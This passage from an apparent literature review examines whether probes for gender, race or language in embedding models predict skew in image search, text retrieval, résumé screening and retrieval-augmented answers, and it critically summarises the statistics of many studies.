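Kong and colleagues predicted gender from CLIP's embeddings in two ways. First, they trained a small neural network on the embeddings, and it reached an F1 score of 92.8%. Second, they checked whether each image was closest to the plain query, the query with "male" in front, or the query with "female" in front. The second method needed no training and worked better, with an AbsBias of 0.056 compared with 0.140 for the network. The network was trained on MS-COCO photographs, so it may have been less accurate on Google's images.

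Easily recoverable gender is useful here because the operator can balance the results without gender labels from another source. An auditor who rejected every model with easily recoverable gender would therefore also reject the models on which this balancing works best.

Even with perfect gender labels, the method lowered recall from 58.3% to 49.1%. If a collection has few pictures of male nurses, the method has to add men who aren't nurses. Kong and colleagues consider this a minor problem for web search, where images are plentiful. It would be a bigger problem for a recruiter with 20 qualified candidates.

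### Less skew with the same probe accuracy

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a direct test because it reports both probe accuracy and retrieval skew for the same edits to CLIP. One edit, an existing method called SFID, replaces each of the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting gender with a constant. The other, which the paper introduces, uses INLP to remove five directions from the embeddings and then adds back the same neutral vector to every item.

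They measured skew on Flickr30K with gender-neutral captions. To get Skew@100 for a query, they divided each gender's share of the top 100 images by its share of the collection, took the logarithm and kept the largest absolute value. Skew is therefore zero when the results match the collection's gender proportions, whereas Kong and colleagues want equal numbers. In a balanced collection, a skew of 0.172 would mean a split of about 58 to 42, and 0.07 about 53 to 47.

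| Version of CLIP (ViT-B/32) | Gender probe accuracy | Skew@100 | Recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.7% | 0.172 | 58.9% |
| 100 coordinates replaced | 94.0% | 0.074 | 58.5% |
| Five directions removed | 67.7% | 0.070 | 59.7% |

Replacing the coordinates cut the skew by more than half, and removing the five directions left almost the same amount of skew. The first edit barely changed the probe's accuracy, while the second greatly reduced it. An auditor who saw just the probe scores would have concluded that only the second edit worked.

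The explanation is probably that Zhao and colleagues trained a new probe after each edit, while the query's vector kept the same weights. CLIP encodes gender redundantly, so the new probe could find it in the 412 coordinates that the first edit left unchanged. If the query's weights picked up gender mainly through the replaced coordinates, the edit removes most of the ranking's gender skew, however much gender information remains elsewhere. This is the difference between δ and *c* in the earlier decomposition of the score. It also shows how loose the ceiling on selection gaps is, since 94% balanced accuracy would allow a gap of 88 percentage points.

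This result needs some caution because the probes used FairFace, a set of face photographs, while the searches used Flickr30K, and the gender coordinates differ between image collections. Zhao and colleagues selected the 100 most useful coordinates separately on FairFace and on another collection, FACET, and only 40 were in both sets, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The skew also varied a lot across their ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.099 for unmodified CLIP and 0.062 after the replacement. If the runs were independent, the drop from 0.172 to 0.074 is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is probably real. The difference between the two edits could easily be due to chance. On the other two models they tested, replacing coordinates reduced skew by only 25% and 14%, and chance could account for either reduction.

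*Evaluating the Fairness of Discriminative Foundation Models in Computer Vision* (2023) compares gender-balanced queries with clipping and with a projection method called fair PCA. When fair PCA was fitted with true group labels, groups no longer differed significantly in their average similarity to the queries, but gender-balanced queries reduced skew in the results the most on Flickr30K. This fits the argument that the query matters as much as the stored vectors, although results can also be skewed when groups have equal average similarity but the tails of their similarity distributions differ.

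### What a correlation of 0.83 measures

*Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest correlation between bias in embeddings and bias in search. The rank correlation between association scores and retrieval outcomes averaged 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10 across 114 analyses. The researchers tested BLIP-2 and two sizes of CLIP, using six groups defined by race and gender.

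The main example uses 1,000 pictures of Black women. Each picture has an association score (SC-EAT) based on its similarity to 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words. Each picture also served as a query to retrieve the 500 closest of about 20,000 words, and human ratings of how pleasant those words are were then averaged. Pictures with higher association scores tended to retrieve more pleasant words.

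Both numbers come from the same cosine similarities, so a strong correlation between them was likely from the start, even with the variation between groups, from about 0.5 to above 0.9. If a picture's embedding is close to pleasant words, its association score will be high and its nearest words will be pleasant. Ghate and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the variation makes the relationship nontrivial, but both numbers still depend on the same similarities.

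The 114 analyses also include 42 baselines that don't test bias. These check, for instance, whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words, or whether the words "Black woman" retrieve pictures of Black women. A model could do well on them just by being accurate.

One of the eight experiments closely resembles the recruiter's search. Its queries are sentences containing a trait word such as "happy", and the collection has 6,000 faces, 1,000 from each group. Most of the faces are synthetic blends of pairs of photographs, because the original database has only 597 people. For each word, Ghate and colleagues measured whether its embedding was closer to one group's faces than to a mixture of all groups, and calculated that group's share of the 500 faces retrieved. The average correlation between the two measures was 0.78.

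This result is useful evidence on whether average score gaps predict who gets selected, a question Cyberey and colleagues' work left open. In their simulations, the correlation between score gaps and selection was 0.13 for résumés and 0.89 for essays. The image result is closer to the one for essays, even though only about 8% of the faces were selected. It suggests that the average similarity gap is a fair but imperfect guide to selection in CLIP-style search.

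The evidence from image search supports auditing with gender probes much less than auditing with association scores. An association score depends on the query, whereas a gender probe uses only the stored vectors and can predict gender perfectly even when every association score is zero.

Like Sivakumar and colleagues' correlations, these compare items within one model. They can show which words will return mostly White faces, but not which of the three models is the most biased. For the same reason, Ghate and colleagues' finding that "propagation" is stronger in larger models doesn't mean that larger models have more unequal results. In the baseline with pleasant pictures and words, the correlation was 0.80 for the smaller CLIP and up to 0.88 for the larger one. The larger model's retrieval followed its associations more closely, but it could do so even if those associations were weaker.

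### Comparing many models

A company choosing an embedding model needs a comparison across models. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), also led by Ghate, covers 131 CLIP models, the largest collection in this literature. The researchers found that the choice of training data predicts a model's association scores better than its size or architecture does. They related those scores to the models' performance, but not to the gender balance of search results.

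Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found that the ranking of models by bias depends heavily on the images. They measured the performance gap between pictures of men and of women when 29 CLIP models retrieved the correct captions, first on the whole collection and then on groups of similar pictures. The models' order on the whole collection correlated at 0.59 with their order on watermarked pictures, but only at 0.29 for music, 0.16 for people walking, −0.01 for sports and −0.12 for guitars. The model with the fourth-smallest gender gap overall had the largest gap on pictures with guitars.

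Some of this instability must be noise, because the groups could contain as few as 100 pictures. But if the order really changes between collections, no single probe score can predict it for every collection. An auditor would have to probe the collection that the search engine will use, as Orgad and Belinkov's results with classifiers also suggested.

Ramos and colleagues then trained captioning and question-answering systems on ten of the models. They looked for correlations between bias in the original model, which they measured in two ways, and bias in the finished system. One of the two measures was MaxSkew, a standard measure similar to Skew@100 that *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) also uses. None of the 28 correlations was significant. With ten models, however, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, and their highest was 0.61.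 The models' embeddings also became much more alike after being adapted to the same language model, which may have erased the original differences. Plain image search has no such step, so this result is only weak evidence about it.

The outcome measures are also sensitive to image backgrounds. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) blurred the backgrounds of test images but not the people. Even weak blurring drastically changed the retrieval results and changed which CLIP variants looked most biased according to MaxSkew. If pictures of men more often have outdoor backgrounds, a query that favours outdoor scenes will return more men. A gender probe can use the same backgrounds, so probe scores and skew could rise together even if neither had much to do with how the model represents people.

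Newer vision-language models answer questions in text, and auditors could measure these answers too. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment with pictures of workers whose gender was unclear. When the models had to choose a gender, they tended to answer "male", but the pictures' nearest neighbours in a small set of clearly gendered images seemed to follow the models' internal representation instead. The embeddings may therefore be a better guide than the model's answers to the results of a search engine built on such a model. However, the researchers warn that distances in these embedding spaces may be unreliable, even after correction.

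No published study appears to have correlated probe scores with retrieval skew across a large set of vision-language models. The 29 models that Ramos and colleagues used would be enough to detect a moderately strong relationship, since a correlation above about 0.37 would be significant. With 131 models, the threshold would be about 0.17. A researcher would need to probe the same images that the searches rank. If most of the probes were close to perfect, the researcher would also need to use compression or the distance between groups instead of accuracy.

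## Tracing and changing the attribute signal inside text retrievers

A probe trained on a model's finished vectors doesn't show how gender information got into them or how the model uses it. Chen and colleagues investigated both questions inside five dense retrievers. They used only gender-neutral queries, unlike Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues in their removal test.

The queries come from Grep-BiasIR, a set of 118 web searches. Each has one relevant and one irrelevant document, and each document has a male, a female and a neutral version, which makes 708 texts. For the query "career opportunities nurse", the relevant document recommends nursing as a career for women, for men or for "you", and the three versions are otherwise identical. The query's vector doesn't change, so any difference in score comes from the swapped words.

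Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the gendered versions tended to score lower than the neutral one, and the male version higher than the female one. This pattern appeared in all five models. The male advantage is the difference that matters for the recruiter. The lower scores of gendered versions are harder to call bias, because an article about nursing for men is a narrower answer to the query than one for everybody.

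### Swapping parts of two computations

To find where the difference arises, Chen and colleagues used activation patching. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the lower-scoring version of a document and record the score.
2. Run it on the higher-scoring version and save the activations.
3. Run the lower-scoring version again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. If the score rises, that activation carries some of the difference.

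Activation patching measures the total effect of a change. Path patching separates direct effects from indirect ones by changing only what one component passes to a particular later component. Chen and colleagues used path patching mainly on attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

They measured the effect of a patch as

$$\text{PE}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1+(s_{\text{high}}-s_{\text{low}})^2}},$$

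which gives less weight to pairs whose scores barely differ. They describe a value of 1 as a patch that explains the whole difference, but the formula only approaches 1 when the difference is large. A patch that closes a gap of 1 point completely gets 0.71, and one that closes a gap of 0.1 gets 0.10. The effects they report for individual connections between heads, mostly 0.02 to 0.08, are therefore not percentages of the gap.

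Patching the gendered words changed the score from the first layer onwards. Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal originates in the input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before processing it. This is expected because the two versions differ only in those words, so the rest of the signal's path is more informative.

Three of the models use the final vector of a special marker token as the embedding of the whole text. In the one the paper examines most closely, the gendered words became less important in later layers and the marker became more important, which suggests that attention moves the signal from the words to the marker. The other two models average the vectors of all tokens, so the signal can reach the embedding without moving to another token. In these models, the gendered words stayed about equally important across layers.

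Path patching then identified a few attention heads in the last layers. In the models built on DistilBERT, which has six layers, five heads in the last two layers carried the difference, and heads 3 and 11 of the final layer had the strongest effects. The same two head numbers stood out in the final layer of the 12-layer BERT model, probably because DistilBERT's developers initialized it with every other layer of BERT. Four of the five models are therefore closely related, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general mechanism than agreement between unrelated models would be. In the fifth, MiniLM, the effects were smaller and spread over more heads.

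### Heads that carry more than gender

Chen and colleagues tested whether these heads matter by replacing each one's output with its average over all tokens and documents. The score differences shrank, most of all between male and female versions. But the largest differences between gendered and neutral versions did not shrink. In those pairs, the neutral version scored higher because its neutral word also appeared in the query, as with "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?".

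The heads also attended more to query words in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads carry term-matching signals as well as gender. But a dense retriever embeds a document without access to the query, so the heads cannot detect matching words. More likely, they carry the document's main content words into its vector, and the dot product then compares that vector with the query's. Either way, disabling these heads to remove gender could also harm ordinary search.

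In these models, gender words change scores on queries where they should make no difference, but a probe can't measure the size of the effect. Every gendered document in the collection contains an explicit marker such as "women" or "men", which a probe should usually be able to detect, yet many of these documents scored about the same in both versions. The score difference also depends on the query's lean, *c* in the earlier decomposition.

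### Pushing the signal in either direction

Chen and colleagues next tried to control the models' preferences by steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs. The vector was the average difference between the activations for two versions, such as male and female, multiplied by a coefficient between −5 and 5. They added it in one of two places and tested this on 100 documents.

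Adding the vector to the embeddings of gendered words reduced the difference between male and female scores whether the coefficient was positive or negative. Chen and colleagues leave open whether this is real neutralisation or just noise. The added vector is five times as large as the usual difference between "he" and "she", so it may simply overwhelm both embeddings and give the model nearly the same input for each word.

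Adding the vector to the outputs of the final-layer heads with a coefficient of 5 favoured the female versions, while a coefficient of −5 favoured the male ones. An operator could in principle use this to cancel a male advantage, but Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the search still returned relevant documents. Steering these heads could easily make the results worse because they also carry content words.

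The study measures score differences between two versions of one document, not how much exposure competing people receive. The models have at most 12 layers, far fewer than in the large embedding models that companies now buy, and the 118 queries cover only a small part of what people search for. Chen and colleagues concentrated on attention, although their first results suggested that the feed-forward layers, the models' other main components, may play a role.

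### Information that is present but unused

Chen and colleagues did not train any probes. In *Causal Probing for Dual Encoders*, Wallat, Hinrichs and Anand (2024) probed each layer of one dense retriever, the 12-layer TCT-ColBERT, for six properties, none of which was gender. They then erased each property, one layer at a time, to see whether retrieval got worse.

| Property | Could a probe detect it? | Did erasing it hurt retrieval? |
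|---|---|---|
| Importance of a term | Yes | Yes, mainly in layers 9 and 10 |
| Keyword match (BM25 score) | Yes | Yes, mainly in layers 9 and 10 |
| Type of question | Yes | Yes, mainly in layers 10 and 11 |
| Named entities | Yes | Yes, in almost every layer |
| Similarity in meaning | Yes | No substantial effect |
| Which phrases refer to the same thing | Yes | No substantial effect |

A successful probe was therefore a poor guide to what information the retriever relied on. Probes could also detect the properties in the last layer, but erasing them there had little effect, except for named entities. An auditor with access only to stored vectors would be probing that layer.

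It is surprising that erasing semantic similarity had no effect on a model built to match meanings, but this may reflect the erasure more than the model. The probe received the average of the query's and the passage's vectors, and the eraser removed a single direction. TCT-ColBERT could still compare the two texts along all the other directions. The lack of effect shows only that the model did not need that direction, so it may still use semantic similarity.

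The positive results also have a weakness. Wallat and colleagues deleted random directions to check that erasure did not damage the probes in general, but they compared retrieval after erasure only with the unaltered model's retrieval. They removed eight dimensions for named entities, and some of the loss in retrieval could come from general damage.

Gender may not behave like any of these six properties. Deleting it from Contriever's final vectors did hurt retrieval for queries that depend on gender. The experiment is still the right model for an audit because it tests separately, on the same vectors, whether a property is present and whether the retriever uses it.

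### Training a ranker to ignore gender

Other studies change the model and check whether the rankings become more neutral. Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021), in *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, applied adversarial training to two small BERT rankers. These rankers read the query and document together and compute one vector for the pair, so they re-rank candidates and can't search stored embeddings. The adversary tries to predict from that vector whether the text is gendered or neutral.

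They tested the rankers on 215 queries, such as "how important is a governor?", for which two researchers agreed that gender bias in the results would be socially problematic. They measured the outcome with NFaiRR, the score that is higher when passages have few gendered words or an even mix.

| Ranker with four layers | NFaiRR | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.854 | 0.216 |
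| Adversarial, best balance | 0.900 | 0.215 |
| Adversarial, most neutral | 0.931 | 0.160 |
| Candidates in random order | 0.948 | n/a |

(Mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage.)

A random order (last row) is more neutral than any of the trained rankers, so a method could raise NFaiRR simply by making the ranking worse. That can't be the main explanation here, because reaching 0.931 by shuffling would require shuffling the results of about 82% of queries, which would lower the mean reciprocal rank to roughly 0.06 or less. The version with the best balance made the results more neutral with almost no loss in ranking quality.

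Rekabsaz and colleagues measured the outcome but did not report how well a new probe could recover gender after training. The adversary's failure during training does not show that gender was removed, since earlier research found that a newly trained classifier can often recover what the original adversary missed. The adversary's task also differs from the auditor's, because the adversary predicts whether a text is gendered rather than which gender it describes. If every biography in the recruiter's collection contained "he" or "she", all of them would count as gendered, and the training would not directly push the ranker to treat men and women alike.

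A follow-up, *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters* (Masoudian, Volaucnik and colleagues, 2024), reports gender-probe results for an occupation classifier and ranking fairness for a separate search model. It describes small gates that scale down parts of a language model's activations, and an operator can set their strength anywhere from zero to full after training. In a BERT model that predicts occupations from biographies, a gender probe's balanced accuracy was 58.7% with the gates fully on, compared with 67.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, and occupation accuracy was 85.0% against 84.6%. In the search model, turning the gates fully on raised the fairness score NFaiRR from 0.903 to 0.970 but lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.234 to 0.168.

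But these are two different models, trained in different ways. The occupation model was trained to defeat an adversary that predicted gender. The search model was trained to give neutral documents higher scores, with no adversary, and Masoudian and colleagues did not probe it. It may have learned to rank gendered text lower by getting better at recognising it, in which case a probe would have found gender easier to extract. The two results therefore don't show how ranking bias changes with extractability.

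*Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* intervenes more directly. A Backpack model stores several vectors for each word, called senses, and represents a text as a weighted sum of them. The researchers compared the senses of opposite words such as "he" and "she" and chose the two senses in which these pairs pointed most strongly in opposite directions. They halved these two senses whenever the model scored a document.

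The model re-ranked the top 100 passages from BM25. On Rekabsaz and Schedl's 1,765 neutral queries, halving the two senses lowered Rank Bias by 10% to 17%, depending on the cut-off and how words were counted. On the standard test queries, the mean reciprocal rank fell only from 0.334 to 0.325. This is good evidence that the two senses contribute to the skew, though most of the skew remained.

Here too, nobody probed the altered representation. A probe's accuracy might have changed little, because if an edit halves the values along a direction, a newly trained probe can double its weight on that direction. Accuracy also changed little when Zhao and colleagues replaced 100 coordinates in CLIP.

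### Language as a test case

The closest thing to a joint measurement in text retrieval concerns language, not gender. A retriever tends to favour documents in the language of the query, even when documents in other languages answer it better. Language is also easy to recover from the vectors. In *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval*, Huang, Yu and colleagues trained linear probes to tell 16 languages apart, then trained retrievers to remove the language signal from their vectors.

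The LANCER method adds a penalty to ordinary retrieval training, equal to the average absolute correlation between each number in the embedding and each language label. If all the correlations were zero, every language would have the same average embedding, which LEACE enforces after training. The table shows results on LAReQA, where every question has one correct answer in each of 11 languages. The score is mean average precision, which is high only if all the correct answers rank near the top. A retriever that found only the answer in the question's own language would score about 9 out of 100.

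| Retriever | Probe accuracy before | Score before | With LEACE | With LANCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDPR | 97.9% | 25.5 | 33.4 | 39.3 |
| mContriever | 98.0% | 31.1 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| LaBSE | 81.6% | 62.9 | 61.2 | 64.5 |

During LANCER training, linear probes for language became less accurate in all three models, and all three got better at mixed-language search, as an auditor would hope. LaBSE, the model with the least recoverable language, was also by far the best at this search before LANCER training. But its developers had trained it on millions of translated sentence pairs, which could explain both facts.

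How well a linear probe can detect a text's language is only loosely related to how well the rankings turn out. LEACE should prevent a linear probe from detecting language in the data it was fitted on, yet it improved the rankings less than LANCER did and made LaBSE's slightly worse. A small neural network could still recover the language after LANCER. An auditor who ranked the methods by how little language a linear probe could find would probably have put them in the wrong order.

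Huang and colleagues also measured retrieval quality rather than the share of places that each language received. Some of the improvement must have come from something other than reduced language bias, because LANCER also raised mContriever's average NDCG@10 from 37.8 to 50.1 on MIRACL, where each search covers documents in a single language and a preference for the query's language can't affect the results. Better evidence of reduced bias is that retrieval quality fell less for LANCER's models as the researchers added more languages to the collection.

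Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, used 900 Chinese questions and the embedding model multilingual-e5-large to search a collection with equal numbers of passages in ten languages. After excluding the correct answers from each top 20, they found that 97.7% of the remaining passages were in Chinese. Editing the embeddings lowered this to 40.4%, still about four times the share of Chinese in the collection.

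The edit uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each embedding as a combination of a few thousand features from a much larger set and then reconstructs the embedding from them. Kim and colleagues deleted features that were active in at least 99.9% of a language's texts. Reconstructing the embeddings without deleting anything barely changed the results, so the edit's effect came from the deletion.

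One comparison by Kim and colleagues is particularly relevant to probes. Some of the features they deleted were active in nearly all texts of just one language, and so identify that language very well. Deleting only those features lowered average NDCG@20 from 0.536 to 0.518, while also deleting features shared by several languages raised it to 0.653. The features that best identify a language were apparently not the main ones distorting the ranking. Kim and colleagues did not count places in this comparison or train a probe on the edited vectors. They drew two-dimensional maps in which the languages overlapped more after the edit, but such maps are a poor substitute for a probe. On a second embedding model, jina-embeddings-v3, the full edit raised NDCG@20 only from 0.540 to 0.543.

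A simpler method may also work. *SHIFT* (2026) estimates a vector for each language and subtracts it from the stored embeddings of documents in that language. It leaves the query unchanged and reports significantly better multilingual retrieval.

These results are encouraging for attribute removal, but language is an easier case than gender. A question in Chinese is itself a Chinese text, so its vector presumably leans strongly towards other Chinese texts. The same holds for other languages, so in the earlier notation *c* is large for all queries, and removing the attribute affects almost every one. The word "engineer" is less closely tied to being male than a Chinese question is to Chinese, so removing gender may change the recruiter's results much less.

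## Hiring searches and retrieval-augmented answers

Two audits ran searches much like the recruiter's, with job descriptions as the queries and résumés as the documents. Both put different names on the same résumé, so any consistent gap between groups had to come from the names.

### Identical résumés, different names

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models built on the language model Mistral-7B. They used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. At the top of each résumé they put the surname Williams and a first name, drawn from 20 names for each of four groups (Black men, Black women, White men and White women). For each job description, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosine similarity and tested whether significantly more of them had names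 from one group than from another. They ran 27 tests for each comparison between groups, one for each combination of model and occupation.

| Comparison | Tests favouring the first group | Tests favouring the second group |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| Male and female names | 51.9% | 11.1% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% |
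| White men and White women | 18.5% | 25.9% |
| Black men and Black women | 14.8% | 66.7% |

(No whole number of tests out of 27 gives 8.6%, so the first row may combine several cut-offs.)

Black men clearly did worst. The gender results are harder to interpret. Women were favoured in more tests than men among both White and Black names, yet men were favoured in more tests when the races were pooled. This can happen because the pooled tests apply one cut-off to both races, but it makes "the models favour men" an unreliable summary.

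The percentages are shares of tests that were significant, and with this much data a tiny gap can be significant. Human resources workers had the fewest selections of any occupation, but their shortlists for all 27 job descriptions still add up to about 4,750 places. If a test pools them, men would need only 51.5% of the places for a significant result. The selection rates would then be 10.3% for men and 9.7% for women, well within the four-fifths rule.

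The race result also depends on how common the names are. To reflect the US population, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text collection as the names of Black men. When they used equally frequent names instead, Black names won 51.9% of the tests and White names 22.2%. The result with unequal frequencies is probably the better guide to who would lose places, because real applicants' names also differ in frequency. But the reversal suggests that erasing race from the embeddings might leave part of the gap.

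The models did not simply follow occupational stereotypes. GritLM favoured women's names for engineering jobs, although women make up only 15.4% of that category in US employment statistics. All three tests that favoured women came from GritLM, none from the other two models. The query's lean for "engineer", *c* in the earlier notation, can apparently differ even between models with the same ancestor.

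Wilson and Caliskan also cut the résumés down to a name and a job title. This presumably makes gender easier to extract, because the name is a larger part of the text. The share of gender tests with a significant result rose from 63% to 85.2%, as expected if extractability and bias go together. But all of the additional results favoured women. A probe score has no direction, so the recruiter couldn't have used it to predict which group would gain.

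### When a line break matters as much as a name

Seshadri and colleagues tested four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They used 525 résumés written by a language model, 1,175 from a public collection, and 154 job postings. They drew on 100 first names for each of the same four groups and used two measures:

- *Non-uniformity* is how often the groups' shares of the top 5% or 10% differ significantly from equal shares.
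- *Exclusion* is the share of the top *n* résumés that drop out when the name changes.

Which model is fairest depends on the measure. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small did best on non-uniformity, but it and OpenAI's larger model had the highest exclusion. Cohere's embed-english-v3.0 had the lowest exclusion but the highest average non-uniformity. A single probe score therefore could not rank the models correctly on both measures.

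The favoured group also differed by model. In the top 10%, White men were the largest group 72.73% of the time with Mistral's model, and White women were the largest group 48.05% of the time with Cohere's.

Exclusion was high everywhere. On the generated résumés, 45.75% of the top five dropped out when the name was changed to one associated with another gender or race. But changing the name to another from the same group had almost the same effect. In Mistral's model, replacing line breaks with spaces pushed out 72.76% of the top five.

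One would expect this instability when many résumés have nearly identical scores. A résumé reaches the top five partly because its name and formatting happen to suit the query, so it can drop out when either changes. A gender probe can't detect this, so a high exclusion rate on its own is weak evidence of gender bias.

With Mistral's model, 63.28% of the résumés in the top five dropped out when a man's name was changed to a woman's, compared with 27.93% for the reverse. With the other three models, résumés dropped out more often when a woman's name was changed to a man's.

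Seshadri and colleagues also had six language models summarise the résumés, as might happen in a second stage of the hiring pipeline. Changing the gender of the name made almost no measurable difference to the summaries, so for gender the main concern is the ranking stage.

Neither audit compares these outcomes with a probe, and no other study of hiring or retrieval-augmented generation described here reports both a probe score and a ranking outcome for a current embedding model. Adding probes would be easy, since an auditor can store the vectors from all seven embedding models. But with only seven models, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, so a useful comparison would need more models.

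### Removing race and gender from a model that decides

Some employers may instead ask a chat model whether to interview each candidate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* with pairs of real IT résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. With a short prompt and an instruction not to discriminate, four open models had racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points. When the prompt also described the employer, using text from Meta's careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B grew to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Gender gaps followed the same pattern but were generally smaller, and they favoured women.

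Recent results also suggest that chat models rarely favour men in hiring. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested thirteen models and found a significant preference for men only in GPT-3.5-turbo (1.92 points). Claude 3 Haiku had the largest preference for women (5.80 points).

Karvonen and Marks then neutralised race and gender inside the models:

1. At each layer, they computed the average activations for two groups, such as men and women, on a separate set of synthetic prompts.
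2. They took the difference between the averages as the gender direction, after scaling each number by its usual spread.
3. While the model read a résumé, they moved the activations' component along this direction to the midpoint between the groups. They did this for every token at every layer.

The gaps fell to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in every case. The method also worked when the only sign of race was membership of a college's alumni network, even though the directions came from prompts with explicit signals.

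Nguyen and Tan (2025) had less success in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They looked for a part of a model's activations where a change would affect its decision in the same way as changing the applicant's name. In Gemma 2B, which favoured White and Asian applicants, the best results came from a 500-dimensional subspace of the 2,048-dimensional activations. Averaging the activations in this subspace across applicants reduced the bias by 37% to 57%, but the method could fail when the prompt format changed.

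The table compares these tests with two earlier ones on retrievers.

| Model | What the researchers removed | Where | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Gender, with INLP | Finished vectors | Difference in retrieval quality between queries about women and about men | None |
| CLIP | Five gender directions | Finished vectors | Gender skew in the top 100 images | From 0.172 to 0.070 |
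| Gemma and Mistral chat models | One race and one gender direction | Every token and layer | Gap in interview rates | From as much as 11 points to under 2.5 |
| Gemma 2B | Differences within a race subspace | Hidden states inside the model | Differences in decisions between races | 37% to 57% smaller |

The chat models and Contriever gave opposite results, most likely because the experiments were designed differently. The paired résumés differed only in their signals of race and gender, so only those signals could cause a consistent gap, and completely removing that information had to close it. The Contriever queries about women and about men differed in many other ways, including which documents could answer them. Real applicants' résumés also differ in many other ways, so removing the information may close only part of the gap in the recruiter's search.

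One side effect of the intervention was that Gemma-3 12B's average acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Correcting bias can't explain all of this 13.5-point rise, although Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to it. Even with gaps of 12 points for both race and gender, raising everyone to the most favoured group's rate would add only about 12 points to the average. Deleting random directions, as in the LEACE experiments, would help to show how much of the rise comes from general disturbance to the model.

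These experiments are good evidence that race and gender information causes the gaps in paired decisions, but much weaker evidence that a probe can predict those gaps. The names in the résumés were equally visible with and without the text about Meta, so a probe would probably have succeeded in both settings. Yet the gap in Mistral's model went from about 2 points to 11.

Karvonen and Marks tried to forecast bias from inside the models by measuring how strongly internal features affected the choice between "yes" and "no", then checking whether features related to race or gender were common among the strongest. Models with more race or gender features in that group seemed to become more biased in realistic settings. But the researchers had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail gave inconsistent results. Their measure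 is also more directly related to the decision than extractability is, because it depends on how the model uses a feature.

### From a first name to an occupation

Names don't always reveal gender as clearly as pronouns do. In *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) studied 470 first names, ranging from almost exclusively male to almost exclusively female, in four language models. Linear probes predicted a name's more common gender from its embedding with 66% to 77% accuracy. The researchers also estimated a gender direction from nine pairs of words such as "she" and "he". A name's position along this direction was more informative about gender than its whole embedding in two models, about as informative in Llama, and less informative in Mistral.

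They then inserted each name into 270 biographies per occupation from Bias in Bios, with the original names and pronouns removed, and asked the models for the person's occupation. Llama recognised dietitians more often when they had feminine names and pastors more often when they had masculine names.

For each occupation, An and colleagues computed two correlations. The bias coefficient relates how feminine a name is to how often the model gets the occupation right. The internal coefficient relates the name's position along the gender direction to the probability the model gives to the correct occupation. Both are positive when the model predicts the occupation better for more feminine names.

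| Model and occupation | Bias coefficient | Internal coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, pastor | −0.55 | −0.65 |
| Llama, nurse | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| Llama, professor | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Llama, software engineer | −0.09 | −0.22 |
| Mistral, software engineer | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the two coefficients was 0.61 for Llama and 0.76 for Mistral. The coefficients are related, but they can differ widely for individual occupations. An auditor relying on the internal coefficient would have expected a strong preference for masculine names among professors in Llama, where there was almost none, and would have missed the preference for masculine names among software engineers in Mistral.

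The internal coefficient uses the probabilities that the model gives to occupations, so it isn't a measure of extractability either. The auditor has to run the application to get those probabilities.

An and colleagues also found that context changes a name's embedding. The embedding moved towards the female end of the gender direction after the word "nurse" and towards the male end after "comedian". Context generally affected the models' gender predictions most for ambiguous names. A probe applied to whole résumés could therefore pick up occupation through its effect on the name, even if the probe examined only the vector at the name.

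### An answer built on one document

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer. A gap in the ranking can change what users read even if they never see the ranking. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 145 questions that have both male and female answers, such as "Who is a famous athlete known for breaking multiple records?" The system retrieved one document, and the language model had to name one person. Unequal answers to these questions are mainly a representational harm.

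The researchers measured bias in the same way for every part of the system. They scored each document or answer 1 if it was about a woman, −1 if it was about a man and 0 if it was about both or neither, then averaged the scores over all questions. Their "embedder bias" is this average for the top retrieved document. It therefore measures the outcome of the search, not how easily information can be extracted from the embeddings, and it depends on the collection as well as the model.

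They describe the bias of the whole system as

$$R_b=s\,E_b+L_b+\varepsilon,$$

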